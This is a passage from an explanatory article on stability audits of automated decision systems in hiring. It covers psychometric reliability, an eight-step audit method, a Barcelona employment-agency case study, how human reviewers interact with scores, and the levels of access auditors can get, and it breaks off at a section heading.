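# Socio-technical auditing of automated decision systems and tools for stability testing

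## What a stability audit tests

An automated decision system is software that makes or informs decisions about people, together with the settings and human steps involved in using it. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, banks to score borrowers, public agencies to sort benefit claims, and hospitals to pick out patients for extra care. The software may be a large language model or a formula with five terms. An audit checks a system's behaviour against a standard set beforehand. A stability audit checks whether the output stays the same when nothing relevant about the person has changed. For example, it could show that an applicant's score moves by twenty points when she saves her resume as a PDF instead of plain text, even though the file format is irrelevant to her fitness for the job.

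Legal definitions of these systems are broad. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any "computational process that makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit such as hiring, promotion or training. Its examples include keyword screening of resumes, games that measure reaction time, and analysis of facial expression or voice in online interviews. It excludes spreadsheets and spellcheckers if they do not make the decision themselves, so it would presumably cover a spreadsheet formula that rejects applicants. The rules were due to take effect on 1 October 2025, according to the Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

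Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards or rules. How independent it is depends on who does it. In an internal audit, the organisation examines its own system. Its staff can read the code and the training data, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the results and tend not to trust them. In an external audit, the auditors work without the vendor's help, which protects their independence but limits them to what an outsider can obtain, such as a subscription, a set of test resumes and the resulting scores. In a cooperative audit, the auditors work with the vendor or with the organisation that deploys the system, which gives them more access but makes them less independent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits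 of whole AI systems and found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

### Reliability and validity

The case for testing stability comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where reliability means the consistency of a measurement and validity means the extent to which it measures or predicts what it is said to measure or predict. Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of the subject, writes every observed score *X* as a sum:

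*X* = *T* + *E*

Here *T*, the true score, is the average that a person would get over a very long run of repeated measurements, and *E* is the error, whatever else moved the number on that occasion. If the errors have no relation to the true scores, the variances add up as well, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*)

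The ratio runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Auditors don't observe *T* directly, so they measure people twice and correlate the results. This correlation equals the ratio when the errors in the two measurements are unrelated and equally large.

Reliability also puts a ceiling on validity. Suppose that *Y* is later job performance. The noise in the score has no relation to *Y*, so it can only dilute whatever relation *T* has:

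corr(*X*, *Y*) = corr(*T*, *Y*) × √reliability

No correlation exceeds 1, so the score's correlation with performance cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, that correlation can be at most 0.5, even if the true scores matched performance perfectly. The textbook maxim that an unreliable measure cannot be valid is strictly true only when reliability is zero and the score predicts nothing; otherwise, low reliability limits validity without ruling it out.

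A bad result in a stability audit counts heavily against a system, but a good result removes only one reason for doubt, because a system can be consistently wrong, like a kitchen scale that adds fifty grams every time. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) recounts a test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann in which automated phone-interview software returned "English competency" scores for a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese. Such scores would be invalid even if they were consistent. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports an audit of eight AI platforms that people use to screen resumes. Several looked relatively unbiased but could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Their outputs seemed stable or neutral because they were hardly evaluating anyone. A system that gives every applicant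 70 out of 100 is perfectly consistent, but its true scores don't vary, so the reliability ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Reliability is always relative to a facet, psychometricians' term for a dimension along which inputs or conditions vary while the result should not. Three kinds of reliability correspond to three common facets. Test-retest reliability is agreement across time. For example, a person who steps off a bathroom scale and back on should see the same weight. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that are meant to be equivalent, as when a learner driver does about as well on one edition of the theory test as on another. Cross-situational consistency is agreement across settings. Blood pressure readings can lack it because nerves raise them at the clinic but not at home.

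Rhea and colleagues applied all three to software that infers personality from job applications. Scoring the same resume again months later checks test-retest reliability, submitting it as a PDF and as plain text checks parallel forms, and scoring a person from a resume and then from a LinkedIn profile checks cross-situational consistency. A tool can do well on one and badly on another, so a vendor's claim that its product "is reliable" means little unless the vendor names the facet. Each test compares the original input (the control) with a version altered along one facet (the treatment), with everything else kept as constant as possible.

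### Three words for neighbouring things

Here, a system is stable if small or irrelevant changes in its input, or no changes at all, lead to little or no change in its output. Auditors use reliability, a concept from psychometrics, to decide which changes to try and how to express the result. Robustness is stability under larger changes, such as a new population of applicants, damaged inputs or deliberate manipulation. A resume screener may give steady scores across file formats but fail when applicants learn to paste the job advertisement into their resumes in white text.

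Writers on auditing do not keep to these distinctions. Rhea and colleagues sorted the literature by vocabulary and found that some works used "stability", others "reliability" and others "robustness", while some used two of the terms. Several influential works did not address the subject at all. An audit report may certify a system as "robust" when the auditors only reran identical inputs, so what they changed, and by how much, is better evidence than the term they used.

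### Why most hiring audits measure something else

Audits of hiring systems have mostly compared groups. Rhea and colleagues reviewed six studies of hiring tools and found that all of them focused on bias and discrimination. Audits of other kinds of algorithms do not always share this focus. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems and found that 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets. But audits of software that makes decisions about individual people usually start with group disparity, as *Access Denied* (2025) also observes.

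In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment that measures discrimination, typically with matched applications that differ only in a name or some other sign of race or sex. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) traces algorithm audits to that tradition, which partly explains their focus on discrimination. The paper also notes a smaller strand concerned with "procedural regularity", meaning whether an algorithm works consistently and as promised.

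In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 also centre on adverse impact, where a hiring practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate than others. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. If an employer invites 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate selection rates by race, ethnicity and sex and to compare each with the highest. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits "disparate impact audits" because they measure only disparate impact. One commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment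 Decision Tools* had objected that an impact ratio does not show whether the scores are valid.

The federal part of this foundation is weakening. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule in December 2026 rescinding the employee selection guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). In July, the National Law Review had reported the commission's view that rescission would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. New York's requirement is a separate city law.

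Convenience probably matters too. An employer can compute an impact ratio from records of who applied and who was selected, but a stability test requires the system to score the same people again, which the employer may not be able to arrange and the vendor may not want.

Group comparisons cannot replace stability tests. Suppose the software uses a hidden random draw to invite half of a group of 100 men and half of a group of 100 women. The impact ratio is exactly 1. If the software runs again on another day, about half of the 200 applicants will get a different result. Two applicants with identical qualifications can also get different results in the same run. An employer might defend an open lottery among equally qualified applicants, but a vendor that sells a score is offering an assessment of each applicant.

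Real models can come close to this. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained many classifiers to predict student performance, varying only the random seed, the number that initializes the random steps in training. The classifiers mostly agreed with one another. After the researchers applied a standard correction for group fairness to each one, group disparities shrank and accuracy fell slightly, but for 20% of the students, changing the seed now made the prediction resemble a coin flip. Long and colleagues also proved that twenty models could each be wrong about 5% of people, with equal accuracy for every group, and make their mistakes on different people, so that everyone in the data gets conflicting predictions. Group fairness and accuracy therefore don't rule out such disagreement, though the proof doesn't show that deployed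 models disagree this much.

Instability can also distort measurements of disparity. If scores shift under trivial changes, a gap between groups in one run may be partly noise, a point Webster draws from earlier work on counterfactual testing. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) offers empirical support, finding that most standard datasets in fairness research came out close to fair once the analysis accounted for how arbitrary individual predictions were, before any correction for bias.

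The gap has begun to close, at least in research on hiring. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests for demographic effects and also scores unchanged CVs seven times. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) assesses screening systems on their validity and on whether presentation affects their results.

### What "socio-technical" means

A socio-technical audit tests the software and also examines its deployment, its users and the people it affects. The term reflects the view that software is only one part of what produces a decision. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition that includes the model, the code, the input data and "the entire environment surrounding its use". The paper also warns against the "fallacy of the broken part", the habit of looking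 for a faulty component when something goes wrong, although most serious failures result from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows how a wider audit can change findings about gender. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity. The study found five disparities when it followed candidates through the whole process, including impact ratios of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones.

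The effect of unstable scores on people depends on how the scores are used. If a software update raises every applicant's score by five points, an employer that interviews everyone above 90 will interview more people, while one that interviews the top 25 will interview the same people as before.

Which changes should not matter also depends on the setting, and this is harder to decide. Treating like cases alike is an old principle of justice, but *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that consistency alone cannot settle which similarities count. File format is an easy case, but a two-year gap in employment is harder because some employers consider it relevant and many applicants would say it should not concern them. Rhea and colleagues largely avoid ruling on such disputes by holding vendors to their own assumptions. If a product ranks a candidate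 scored from a resume against another scored from a LinkedIn profile, its vendor has already treated the two sources as interchangeable, and an auditor can test that assumption.

### The eight steps

Rhea and colleagues set out their method as a procedure in eight steps, and applied it to Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial personality-prediction tools that both turned out to be substantially unstable:

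1. Context: describe the setting in which people use the system, and its inputs and outputs.
2. Assumptions: identify what the vendor takes for granted about the system's stability.
3. Facets: derive from those assumptions the dimensions along which the output should not change.
4. Data: collect inputs that represent the intended use.
5. Treatments: alter each control along one facet and hold the rest fixed as far as possible.
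6. Metrics and pass marks: choose the statistics that compare control with treatment, and the values that count as stable enough.
7. Queries: submit the controls and treatments to the system and collect the scores.
8. Quantification: calculate the instability on each facet with the chosen metrics.

The auditor sets the pass thresholds before querying the system, because an auditor who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a threshold that the system meets. A vendor who has seen the scores will also readily suggest such a threshold.

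## Defining the system, the people affected and the claims to test

The first three of the eight steps (context, assumptions and facets) come before anyone submits a resume, and they determine how the auditor can interpret the later numbers. An auditor who tests only the software that scores resumes learns nothing about the recruiter who reads the scores, or about a filter that removed half the applicants before scoring began.

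### Where the system begins and ends

Most evaluation covers only the model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The review itself divides a system into six elements: input data, model, output, user interaction, deployment and the wider ecosystem.

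In hiring, drawing the system's boundary around a single tool is misleading because employers seldom use just one. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, give the example of an employer with one program that invites people to apply and another that ranks their resumes. If the first program invites few women, the shortlist will include few women even if the second ranks applicants fairly. Instability can also pass from one stage to the next. If a parser misreads the dates on a two-column resume, the ranking program receives a different work history and gives it a different score, though the ranking program itself is stable. An auditor who can save the output of each stage can find out where the change began.

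Such chains can be long. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists commercial tools for writing job descriptions, finding candidates, matching resumes, predicting personality, analysing video interviews and predicting which employees will stay. According to *Key findings* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, British employers mostly use automation early in recruitment, for jobs with many applicants or for graduates with little experience. The ICO also found employers automatically filtering people out with "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not count the result as a decision, since the software only enforces a fixed rule. An auditor should still map the question, because a web form that loses the answer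 ends an application, just as a low score does.

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, supply questions for drawing the system's boundary: what its stated purpose is, whether the organisation deploying it understands that purpose in the same way, how people use the outputs, whether and how often the vendor updates it, and how well the training data represents the people the system scores. The auditor uses the answers to map the decision points, which are all the places where an application can advance, stop or change its position in the queue. For each point, the auditor records the inputs and outputs, who set the rule, who can change the result and what record is kept.

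### Cut-offs and overrides

Auditors need to take particular care when mapping where the cut-off came from and whether anyone overrides the score. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that applicants who score below a cut-off may be rejected before a recruiter can look at their application. Brown and colleagues discuss the same arrangement in rental housing, where a landlord's software rejects every application below a cut-off. They say the auditor should find out how the landlord chose the cut-off and what justifies it, then test how slight changes to it affect different socio-economic groups.

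The harm that unstable scores can do also depends on where the cut-off is. If 300 of 1,000 applicants score within two points of it, a two-point change in scores could alter up to 300 outcomes, compared with at most ten if only ten applicants score that close.

Employers also choose settings. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruiters set the weights behind many "fit" scores, deciding, for instance, how much adaptability should count. Two employers using the same product may therefore be running different systems, and an audit of one is of little use for assessing the other unless the auditor has recorded the settings.

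The power to override a score is often only formal. The ICO considers human involvement meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Most employers told the ICO that their tools merely supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate and sees each one's answers alongside a red, amber or green rating. In practice, the manager starts with the candidates rated green, may look at some rated amber, and glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejections of red-rated candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

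Surveys differ on how common this is. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes the researcher Kyra Wilson on another, in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. Both surveys rely on organisations' own accounts, which the ICO's findings give reason to doubt. Logs are better evidence, and an auditor can use them to check how long reviewers spend on low-scoring applications and how many low scores they overturn. If reviewers spend four seconds on each application and overturn none of the scores, the rejections are in effect automated.

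People can also ignore software, and an auditor who misses this will overstate the software's effects. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) cites Pruss, who found that judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, and Cheng and colleagues, who found that child-welfare caseworkers reduced some of a tool's racial bias by adopting its assessments selectively.

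### The Barcelona Activa audit

Gemma Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, gives an unusually complete account of how job seekers move through Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The agency searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages and noted what the agency could not see at each.

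| Stage | What happens | What the agency cannot see or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer submits a job description | Whether its wording excludes people; no review procedure exists |
| 2. Assignment | The agency gives the vacancy to one analyst | How that analyst's decisions compare with a colleague's |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the vacancy into filters and search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
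| 4. Search | The analyst queries TalentClue | How the platform matches and ranks people, and which filters analysts use |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns matching profiles | Who is missing from them |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates | Why the analyst included or excluded anyone |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | What happened after the shortlist, in most cases |

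The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. Men and women were hired at nearly equal rates overall, but the results differed by salary. For jobs paying under €15,000, women reached the shortlist about as often as men (a ratio of 1.010). For mid-salary jobs, which paid €15,000 to €24,000, the rates were 7.43% for women and 9.45% for men, a ratio of 0.786, just under the four-fifths line. Above €24,000 the ratio was 0.829. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. She notes that the way the dataset was cleaned or truncated could explain this.

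She could not establish what caused the gaps, so *Applied and Filtered* reports unequal outcomes without attributing them to the software, the analysts or the pool of candidates. TalentClue's filters include sex and age, but nobody recorded whether analysts used them. The vendor did not disclose its matching logic to the agency or to the auditor. The data also lacked qualifications and work experience, so some of the difference may reflect who was suited to which job.

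There are other reasons for caution. Gender is missing from 24% of the records. The near-equal overall result depends on a "hired" label, but the agency does not systematically record what happens after the shortlist. The chi-square tests assume independent observations, but the same candidate can appear in many pairings, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate. The paper also gives discard rates of about 35% for men and 37% for women but elsewhere reports a "highest" rate of about 13% among age groups, so these figures cannot describe the same quantity.

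Galdón-Clavell also has a stake in the method. She works at the auditing organisation Eticas, applied its own procedure, and recommends continuous monitoring that independent evaluation providers could support. This doesn't make the ratios wrong, and anyone can recalculate them, but someone without a stake in the procedure should judge whether it deserves wider use.

The funding terms restricted the audit to bias and fairness, so it did not test reliability. Its map still shows where auditors could test stability. Without access to the vendor's confidential information, an auditor could give the same vacancy to two analysts and compare their keywords and shortlists, or run one saved search twice on an unchanged database.

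### What the vendor takes for granted

A map shows where decisions occur but not what the software's makers believe about the people it scores. Sloane and colleagues devised a matrix of seven elements to identify those beliefs, and developed it further in a journal version, *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (2022). The right-hand column below gives their entries for Humantic AI, one of the two tools Rhea and colleagues audited.

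| Element | What the auditor records | Entry for Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring system | The product's name | Humantic |
| Funnel stage | Sourcing, screening, interviewing or selection | Screening |
| Goal | What the product is for | Personality |
| Data | What it takes in | Resume, LinkedIn profile, Twitter profile |
| Function | How it works, in plain language | Profiles personality to match people with jobs |
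| Assumption | Why the output should be useful | Personality is a good predictor of job fit |
| Epistemological roots | Where that idea comes from, and its critics | Personality types, which are stable over time and predict performance |

Sales material usually supplies the name, stage and goal. The auditor fills in the data and function by interviewing developers and hiring managers and, where possible, inspecting the product. The last row of the matrix requires archival research or prolonged observation of the people who build and use the tool. Outsiders can complete part of the matrix from published case studies and trademark filings.

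The stability tests come from the last two rows. If a vendor sells personality scores on the premise that personality is stable, the same person's score should not change with the file type or the day. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists increasingly dispute how stable personality is, but this doesn't affect the test, which relies only on the vendor's premise. They suggest the same approach for predictive policing, where a risk score that supposedly describes a person should not change when only the person's ZIP code does. A vendor who replied that neighbourhood is relevant to risk would be admitting that the score partly describes the neighbourhood.

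Filling in the matrix takes judgement. The 2021 version listed the roots of Humantic AI as physiognomy, the discredited idea that appearance reveals character, while the 2022 version listed them as personality types, although the listed inputs had not changed. The first entry would lead an auditor to test the system by swapping profile photographs, and the second by scoring the same people again some months later. It would be sensible to have two people complete the lower rows separately and attach the evidence for each entry. Sloane and colleagues called the matrix a proposal and left its evaluation to future work.

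An auditor should also distinguish the vendor's advertised claims from assumptions inferred from the product's design. The vendor can correct or withdraw an advertised claim such as "Our scores are consistent across platforms." The assumption that a resume and a LinkedIn profile are interchangeable may not be written down anywhere, and the auditor has to show that the product depends on it.

### Whose interests an unstable score threatens

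A long list of assumptions produces more tests than anyone can carry out. The framework of Brown and colleagues helps auditors choose among them. The auditor first lists the stakeholders, who are anyone the system could affect, and their interests. For software that grades essays, these include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor and the education regulator. Groups need subdividing where the system may affect their members differently. For example, students who write in a second language might need to be listed separately.

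The auditor then assesses the system on thirteen metrics, one of which is "stability and repeatability", and uses a relevancy matrix to rate how badly a poor result on each metric would threaten each interest. In the essay example, Brown and colleagues rate societal bias as highly relevant to a student's interest in non-discrimination but of low relevance to privacy. They rate transparency about data collection as highly relevant to privacy and of medium relevance to non-discrimination.

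The audit flags any metric that is highly relevant to someone's interest and on which the system does badly. Brown and colleagues want auditors to judge relevance from the context, as independently as possible of the test results, and suggest that separate teams could do the judging and the testing. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that grades are unstable might rate grade stability as less relevant.

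The same instability can receive different ratings in different settings. A grade that varies by half a mark between runs hardly matters on a practice essay, but is serious in an examination where half a mark can decide whether a student gets a university place. The ratings are judgements, so Brown and colleagues require a written justification for each. They call the framework a sketch, and it contains no rule for conflicts between stakeholders. For example, an employer may want frequent updates that improve predictions, while applicants may want the scoring to stay the same until the vacancy closes.

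### Watching before testing

Documents and interviews describe how people are supposed to use a system. Harvey and colleagues argue that auditors should go and look before they run quantitative tests. In what they call a contextual audit, the auditor picks one specific application and observes the people who operate the system there, then reads its documentation and the research behind it. The aim is to answer five questions:

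1. What does the system capture, and what does it infer?
2. How do people or objects become readable to it?
3. How do its users establish what counts as a correct answer, and how did earlier users do so?
4. What assumptions do those supposedly correct answers contain?
5. How could those assumptions cause harm in this particular use?

Harvey and colleagues tried the method on motion capture, in which cameras track markers on a person's body and software infers the position of the skeleton. The researchers trained for a day with practitioners at New York University, then spent two weeks running sessions on the same equipment. The practitioners checked measurements by eye, recalibrating when the figure on the screen looked "wonky" and otherwise trusting the numbers. In effect, they assumed that careful calibration and marker placement would produce valid measurements for any body. The researchers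 learned from the documentation and earlier research that developers had built such systems largely on data from a few thin, male bodies. They derived three facets from this: body size, sex and time.

Harvey and colleagues then tested the system by measuring 24 people with both the cameras and a tape measure, and 12 of them again about a month later. The relationship between the two methods was consistent across sex and sessions, and mostly across body size. The exceptions were shoulder width, where disagreement grew as shoulders got narrower, and standing height, where it grew as people got taller. The researchers treated neither instrument as the truth, a principle they borrow from the sociology of science and call symmetry. Disagreement shows that at least one instrument is inaccurate, but not which one. An auditor can likewise treat neither a recruiter's ranking nor a program's ranking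 as the truth.

Harvey and colleagues stress that their results are exploratory. Their definition of reliability was generous, because they counted a measurement as reliable if the statistical model found no significant variation with the facet. With only 24 people, the model could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers were also less skilled than the practitioners at placing markers, so their tests measured their own skill as well as the equipment.

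Watching how people use a system before designing tests can save an auditor from testing the wrong thing. Suppose applicants upload their resumes as files, but a recruiter copies the text into the scoring tool by hand. Comparing PDF and Word files would then measure an effect that no applicant experiences. The auditor should instead test what information is lost when the recruiter copies the text.

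### One worry, worked through

An applicant might ask, "Does my file type matter?" Sloane and colleagues list file type among the inputs that should not affect a personality score. This is a good first question to turn into a testable claim because hardly anyone will argue that file type should matter. The numbers in this example are invented.

The employer's website accepts resumes as PDF or plain text, and the software ranks all applicants in one list, so the employer and the vendor are assuming that format makes no difference. If the vendor's instructions specify plain text only, the employer alone is making that assumption. The auditor restates it as a testable claim that, for the same resume text and the same job, the software gives the same score whether the applicant uploads a PDF or a text file.

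The facet being tested is file format, so the wording, the job advertisement, the employer's settings and the date of scoring must stay the same. Keeping the wording the same is difficult because converting a two-column PDF to plain text can scramble the order of the sentences. To isolate the effect of format, the auditor starts with plain text and makes a simple PDF from it. Finding out what happens to applicants with elaborate layouts requires a separate test that starts with their real PDFs.

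The auditor takes 200 resumes from applicants for this kind of job, makes both versions of each and submits all 400 files in random order on the same day. The auditor submits some files twice to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Before submitting anything, the auditor and the employer agree that an applicant's two versions may fall on different sides of the cut-off score of 60 for no more than 2% of applicants.

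Suppose that 14 resumes score above 60 as text and below it as PDFs, and that two do the reverse. None of the files submitted twice moves from one side of 60 to the other. The format has changed the result for 16 of 200 applicants (8%), so the system fails the test.

To judge the consequence, the auditor returns to the map of decision points. If the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications, the file type determined whether a person would see those 16 applications. If recruiters read every application and seldom look at the score, the same 8% is a defect worth fixing but may not have kept anyone from getting an interview. In the first case, the employer could convert all files to plain text before scoring them and rescore the people it has already turned away. The auditor can also tell the applicant that the answer is yes, and that 7% of resumes in this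 test passed as text but failed as PDFs.

### Concerns that no test can settle

This procedure does not work for some concerns. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a coin toss. An auditor can test whether the coin is fair, and a broader audit can also examine how the person tosses it. But no number of tosses can show whether anyone should settle the matter by tossing a coin.

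Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements, and a follow-up audit two years later found no significant differences in accuracy for the systems tested earlier. This did not help people who objected to police surveillance, because they objected to how the technology was used, and more accurate software could make that use more effective.

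A job applicant may object that no employer should judge her trustworthiness from her face. An auditor can test part of this objection by checking whether changing her expression changes her score, and whether the scores predict anything. Sloane and colleagues argue that a product that makes such judgments cannot sensibly pass a test of whether it works "as intended" if the intention rests on a false theory. Even if the theory were true, the applicant could still object to the practice.

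The auditor should separate the testable parts of an objection and record the rest in the report, close to the objector's own words, with a statement that passing the audit does not resolve it. The report should also name whoever can decide the matter, such as the employer's board, a works council, a regulator or a legislature. Auditors have no special authority to rule on whether a system should exist, but they can decline the job if they think a certificate would mainly be used to end the argument.

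### Who gets consulted

Rhea and colleagues note wide agreement that stakeholders' interests should shape an audit's scope. In practice, people agree less about who should represent those stakeholders. The ICO's recruitment work drew on more than 30 employers and on research into the views of graduates, civil society, government, trade unions and industry, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). A single audit will consult less widely, but it should try to include rejected applicants. They are harder to reach than recruiters or successful hires, but they know about problems that neither group does, such as an upload page that crashed on a phone.

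A structured form can make the conversations comparable. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) gave experts in financial services a worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected positive and negative impacts, and the measures of success. The researchers then used a language model to draft 107 detailed test scenarios from the answers, with people reviewing each stage. The method draws on working knowledge, but it starts with industry experts, so the scenarios describe people outside the industry as those experts imagine them.

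Consulting affected people changes nothing if the audit's scope is already fixed. Geiger and colleagues report that HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software, hired an independent auditor that found no bias. HireVue had not let the auditor examine its most controversial features, including facial analysis and predictions of job performance, so interviewing applicants about facial analysis would not have altered the result. Geiger and colleagues raise a related doubt about an audit of the hiring company Pymetrics. Pymetrics funded the audit and helped set its scope, and its staff co-wrote the resulting paper.

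One safeguard is to consult before signing the contract, while the scope, facets, sample and pass marks can still change. Afterwards, the auditor can publish a log of what each group asked for, what changed as a result and why other requests were not adopted. If nothing changed, the report should say so. Otherwise, the organisations listed as consulted will appear to have approved the audit.

### Testing the people who read the scores

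Where a recruiter makes the final choice, the recruiter is part of the system and can increase or reduce its instability. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2023) extended auditing to users in a study of targeted advertising. They recorded the advertisements that consenting participants saw in their browsers for a week, then paired the participants at random and swapped their advertisements for another week. Participants responded better to the advertisements aimed at them, but began to get used to their partner's within the second week. An auditor therefore needs to measure users' reactions more than once, since a recruiter, for example, may check every score in the first month and hardly any by the sixth.

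Wilson and colleagues examined AI hiring recommendations in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Participants chose between white and non-white candidates with no AI advice, with neutral advice, or with advice that favoured one group to varying degrees. With no advice or neutral advice, they picked both groups at equal rates. When the advice moderately favoured white or non-white candidates, participants favoured the same group. The University of Washington reported that when the advice was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. This suggests that human review offers weak protection against bad advice, though the experiment varied the AI's bias and not its stability.

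An auditor can adapt the design to stability by showing reviewers the same resumes with different recommendations attached. Each reviewer should see only one version of a resume, since people remember what they have read. Suppose that reviewers advance 80% of the resumes when the software recommends them and 20% of the same resumes when it does not. The recommendation is then worth 60 percentage points. Now suppose that the employer in the file-type example had a recruiter read every resume with the recommendation beside it. A change of format flipped the recommendation for 8% of applicants, so it would change the final outcome for about

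0.08 × 0.60 = 0.048

or 4.8% of them. Human review would have absorbed two-fifths of the instability and passed on the rest. The estimate assumes that reviewers never react against the software, and that applicants near the cut-off are typical. In reality, reviewers may lean on the software more when a case is close, which would push the figure up.

Field data can show how reviewers behave under real workloads, but the comparisons are less controlled. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three arrangements at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal: the AI's recommendations alone, recruiters working without them, and recruiters who check them and then add candidates through their own searches. Separating checking from searching is useful because a recruiter might approve a poor list and then repair it by hand. However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, and may have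 skipped them for particular kinds of vacancy. An auditor with the employer's cooperation could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which vacancies come with recommendations.

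## Obtaining access and data

An auditor who has chosen a claim to test needs a way to run the system and inputs to run through it. Vendors limit access to their software to protect trade secrets, and privacy law limits what anyone may do with applicants' records. Auditors therefore often lack the access or data they want, which rules out some tests.

### What each kind of access allows

The simplest way to get access is to become a customer. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how the campaign group opened free-trial employer accounts on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group posted its own vacancies, applied to them with staff members' CVs and looked at the scores. This is black-box access, in which the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but not how the software produces them.

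*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes systems that return only a decision from those that return a score or a logit, the raw number that a classifier converts into a probability. An auditor who sees only decisions can miss large changes in the score. For example, if the cut-off is 60 and a change of file format lowers a score from 90 to 62, the decision stays the same.

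Decision logs show what the system did with real applicants. With logs alone, an auditor can search for people whom the system scored twice, or for a jump in scores on the day of an update, but cannot alter a resume and score it again. Documents and interviews may explain the jump. For example, a request ticket might show that the vendor replaced its resume parser that day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns leading AI companies, lists request tickets, approval emails and interviews with the staff who run a process among the possible sources.

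| Access | Stability tests it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account, decisions only | Repeat tests and input-change tests, measured as changed decisions | Score changes that do not cross the cut-off |
| Customer account with scores | The same tests, plus the size of each change and its effect on ranking | Retraining, and the cause of any instability |
| Decision logs | Comparisons of people scored twice, and of scores before and after an update | Inputs that no applicant happened to submit |
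| Training data alone | None on the deployed model, though the auditor can compare the people in the data with current applicants | How the deployed model behaves |
| Training data, code and settings | Retraining with new seeds or altered data | The parser, the employer's settings and other live parts |
| Model weights | Unlimited repeat and input-change tests on a frozen copy, and searches for small changes that move a score a long way | The live parts, and retraining from scratch |
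| Design documents and staff interviews | None directly, but they help the auditor choose facets and date updates | Evidence of what the system actually does |

A customer account is enough for repeat and input-change tests because both need only the deployed software's outputs. If *f*(*x*) is the software's score for resume *x*, a repeat test computes *f*(*x*) twice, and an input-change test compares *f*(*x*) with *f*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the same resume altered along one facet. A retraining test compares *f*(*x*) with *g*(*x*), where *g* is the model the vendor would have produced with another random seed or slightly different training data. The vendor never deployed *g* and may never have built it. An outsider can score the same resumes again when the vendor releases its next version, but will not know whether the vendor changed the data, the seed or the parser.

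### Whether black-box access is enough

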